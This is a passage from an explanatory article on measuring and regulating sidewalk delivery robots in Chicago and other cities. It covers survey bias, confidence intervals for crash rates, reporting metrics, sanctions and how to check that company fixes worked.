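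These results are consistent with each other if people don't much mind stepping around a robot that is still new. Most people who reacted to one in the street took its picture. Many of those surveyed had never seen one in person, so the survey answers reflect opinions of the idea of delivery robots more than experience of living with them. Kiwibot provided logistical support for the project, though the city supplied the survey questions.

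Twelve hours without a collision is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/12 per hour, or one collision every four hours. At that rate, 100 robots each working eight hours a day would have 200 collisions a day. The real rate is surely far lower, but the students would have had to watch for much longer to show it.

### Why the pictures differ

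A petition, a complaint line and a street survey can give very different impressions of the same robots. Suppose 20,000 people regularly share the sidewalk with a fleet, and the robots badly obstruct or bump 400 of them (2 percent) in one year.

- A street survey of 82 people would reach one or two of the 400 on average, and there is a 19 percent chance that it would reach none. Nearly everyone would report no trouble.
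- If 5 percent of the 400 complained to the city, it would receive 20 complaints in the year. An official could fairly call that infrequent.
- If a petition reached half of the 400, it would collect 200 accounts of blocked paths and bruises, and the robots would look like a menace.

All of these counts would be correct. The survey shows what a typical passer-by thinks, and the petition shows what can happen to people in the worst encounters. The number of complaints depends mostly on how easy it is to complain and whether people expect an answer.

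To find out how common the problems are, a city should ask a random sample of people who live or work along the routes whether a robot has blocked or hit them in the past month. It would need about 750 answers to measure a 2 percent rate to within one percentage point. It should also survey wheelchair users and blind people separately, because a random sample of that size would include too few of them.

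### One crash in a million miles

When a Coco robot crashed through a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said this was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles. One collision is too little data to show that the true rate is about one per million miles.

Suppose such crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles. The usual 95 percent interval leaves out rates so low that even one crash would be surprising, and rates so high that only one would be. The limits come from these two equations:

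1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

The left side of the first equation is the chance of at least one crash in a million miles, and the left side of the second is the chance of at most one. The true rate could be from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles, or from one crash every 40 million miles to one every 180,000 miles.

The choice of what to count makes even more difference. The companies reported a "handful" of incidents in Chicago in 2025. If that means five, the rate over 30,000 miles is about 167 per million miles. Coco's statement covered only collisions with a certain kind of structure, while the Chicago reports covered any safety incident, including attacks on robots. Neither figure counts robots that merely block the way.

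Miles are also the wrong measure for some problems. A robot waiting outside a restaurant covers no distance, so it can block the door all evening without adding a mile to the company's total. Companies would have to publish these figures for each city and month:

- miles driven, hours on the street and road crossings, with the share of each under a remote operator's control
- an estimate of the number of people passed
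- every contact with a person, including those without an injury and those where the company disputes the person's account
- every stop on a curb ramp, and every stop of more than 30 seconds that leaves less than 36 inches (0.915 m) clear
- complaints from all sources, with duplicates combined, and the time taken to respond
- the dates of major software changes

A city could then calculate the number of contacts per thousand people a robot passes and the number of stops on curb ramps per thousand crossings. The second rate would show how often a robot blocks the way out of the road.

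Rates are also more precise for common events than for rare ones. With ten events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half the measured rate to nearly double it. With 100, it extends roughly 20 percent either way. Chicago's robots may not drive far enough during the pilot for the city to estimate how often they smash glass, but they have probably stopped in people's way often enough for a good estimate of how often that happens. Companies might object that rivals could learn from detailed figures, or that honest reporting would make them look worse than a company that counts fewer incidents. The city could ease the first concern by publishing totals by neighborhood, and common definitions would deal with the second.

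A short official report on each crash would also settle basic facts, such as when Coco's robot hit a bus shelter. *Robots Gone Wild* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, reproduces a news report that puts the crash at about 4 p.m., while GRASP Lab puts it at about 8:30 a.m. GRASP Lab may have swapped the times of Coco's crash and Serve's, since Government Technology says Serve's bus shelter crash happened in the morning. The time matters because Coco partly blamed dull light.

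### Sanctions in use

Cities and other authorities have used several kinds of sanction, though some restrict the robots in advance rather than punish a particular breach.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | West Hollywood's contracts include penalties for accessibility violations and for leaving the permitted area | Somebody has to detect each violation |
| Fleet cap | San Francisco allows three test robots per company and nine in the city | Treats careful and careless companies alike |
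| Suspension | The University of Pittsburgh paused Starship's tests in 2019 | Easy to lift before anyone has shown that the problem is solved |
| Excluded area | La Spata blocked expansion in Chicago's 1st Ward | Residents who want the service lose it too |
| Mandatory data sharing | Washington, D.C., requires sidewalk data from Robot.com | Useful only if the city asks for the right data and uses it |

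How well a fine deters a company depends on the chance of having to pay it as well as the amount. Miami-Dade County considered fines starting at $250. If an authority heard about 5 percent of violations and fined the company for each of those, a violation would cost the company $12.50 on average. If officials upheld only one complaint in five, the average would fall to $2.50, which a company might well accept as a business expense. Making complaints easier could deter violations as much as raising the fine. West Hollywood's first contract with the companies included no penalties, and when Next City wrote about the new contract, it was too early to tell how much money the new terms would raise.

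Pittsburgh's suspension was the fastest of these measures. The university was hosting the tests, so it could act within hours, without waiting for an investigation. A city where restaurants rely on robots would find it harder to stop them all. It could make a more believable threat by proposing to suspend only the robots on one street, or only driving without an operator.

Bans from specific areas are the easiest rules to enforce, because location data show whether a company's robots stay away. Many cities now require operators to share such data in a common format called the Mobility Data Specification. But a ban gives a company no reason to improve unless better performance would let it return. A fleet cap has the same drawback, which a city could fix by letting a company add robots when its robots block ramps less often.

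Cities have so far shown more interest in what the robots record about sidewalks than in how the robots behave. The data Washington requires are about sidewalk defects, such as raised slabs. In June 2026, Los Angeles told its engineers to report on using data from delivery robots to manage city property and perhaps save money (Los Angeles City Council, *Adopted Budget Recommendation*, 2026). The robots' cameras could also show how often a robot blocked the way, but the instruction doesn't cover that.

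The two departments that run Chicago's robot pilot already have stricter rules for shared scooters, which could serve as a model. The City of Chicago's *Scooter Sharing Business Rules* (2023) has separate chapters on fleet size, data, and enforcement and penalties. If the council extends the robot program in 2027, it could ask for robot rules that cover the same subjects.

People can also sue without waiting for the city to act. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports that lawyers filed two class actions in October 2026 accusing Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information. Biometric information means body measurements that can identify a person, such as face geometry. A class action combines many small claims, so it can cost a company enough to get its attention. But these cases concern privacy, so a win would not help someone stuck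 behind a robot on a narrow sidewalk.

### Checking that a fix worked

After the bus shelter crashes, Chicago held both companies responsible for the cost of the glass, and Serve put a joking apology on an advertisement at the repaired shelter. Both companies made changes after those crashes, and Coco made changes after the August cluster. These changes may all have worked, but the only public evidence that they did is the companies' own statements.

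When crashes are rare, waiting for another one takes too long, and an inspector could learn more in an afternoon by sending robots past a clean sheet of glass. Even if the old rate was exactly one crash per million miles, Coco would have to drive about 3 million miles without a repeat to show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate was lower. The two companies together drove 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, and at that pace 3 million miles would take 100 years.

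Everyday obstruction is much easier to check. If a fleet stopped on curb ramps 100 times in the month before a software update and 60 times in the month after, with about the same number of crossings, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the drop. The city could then ask the company about the 60 stops that still happened.
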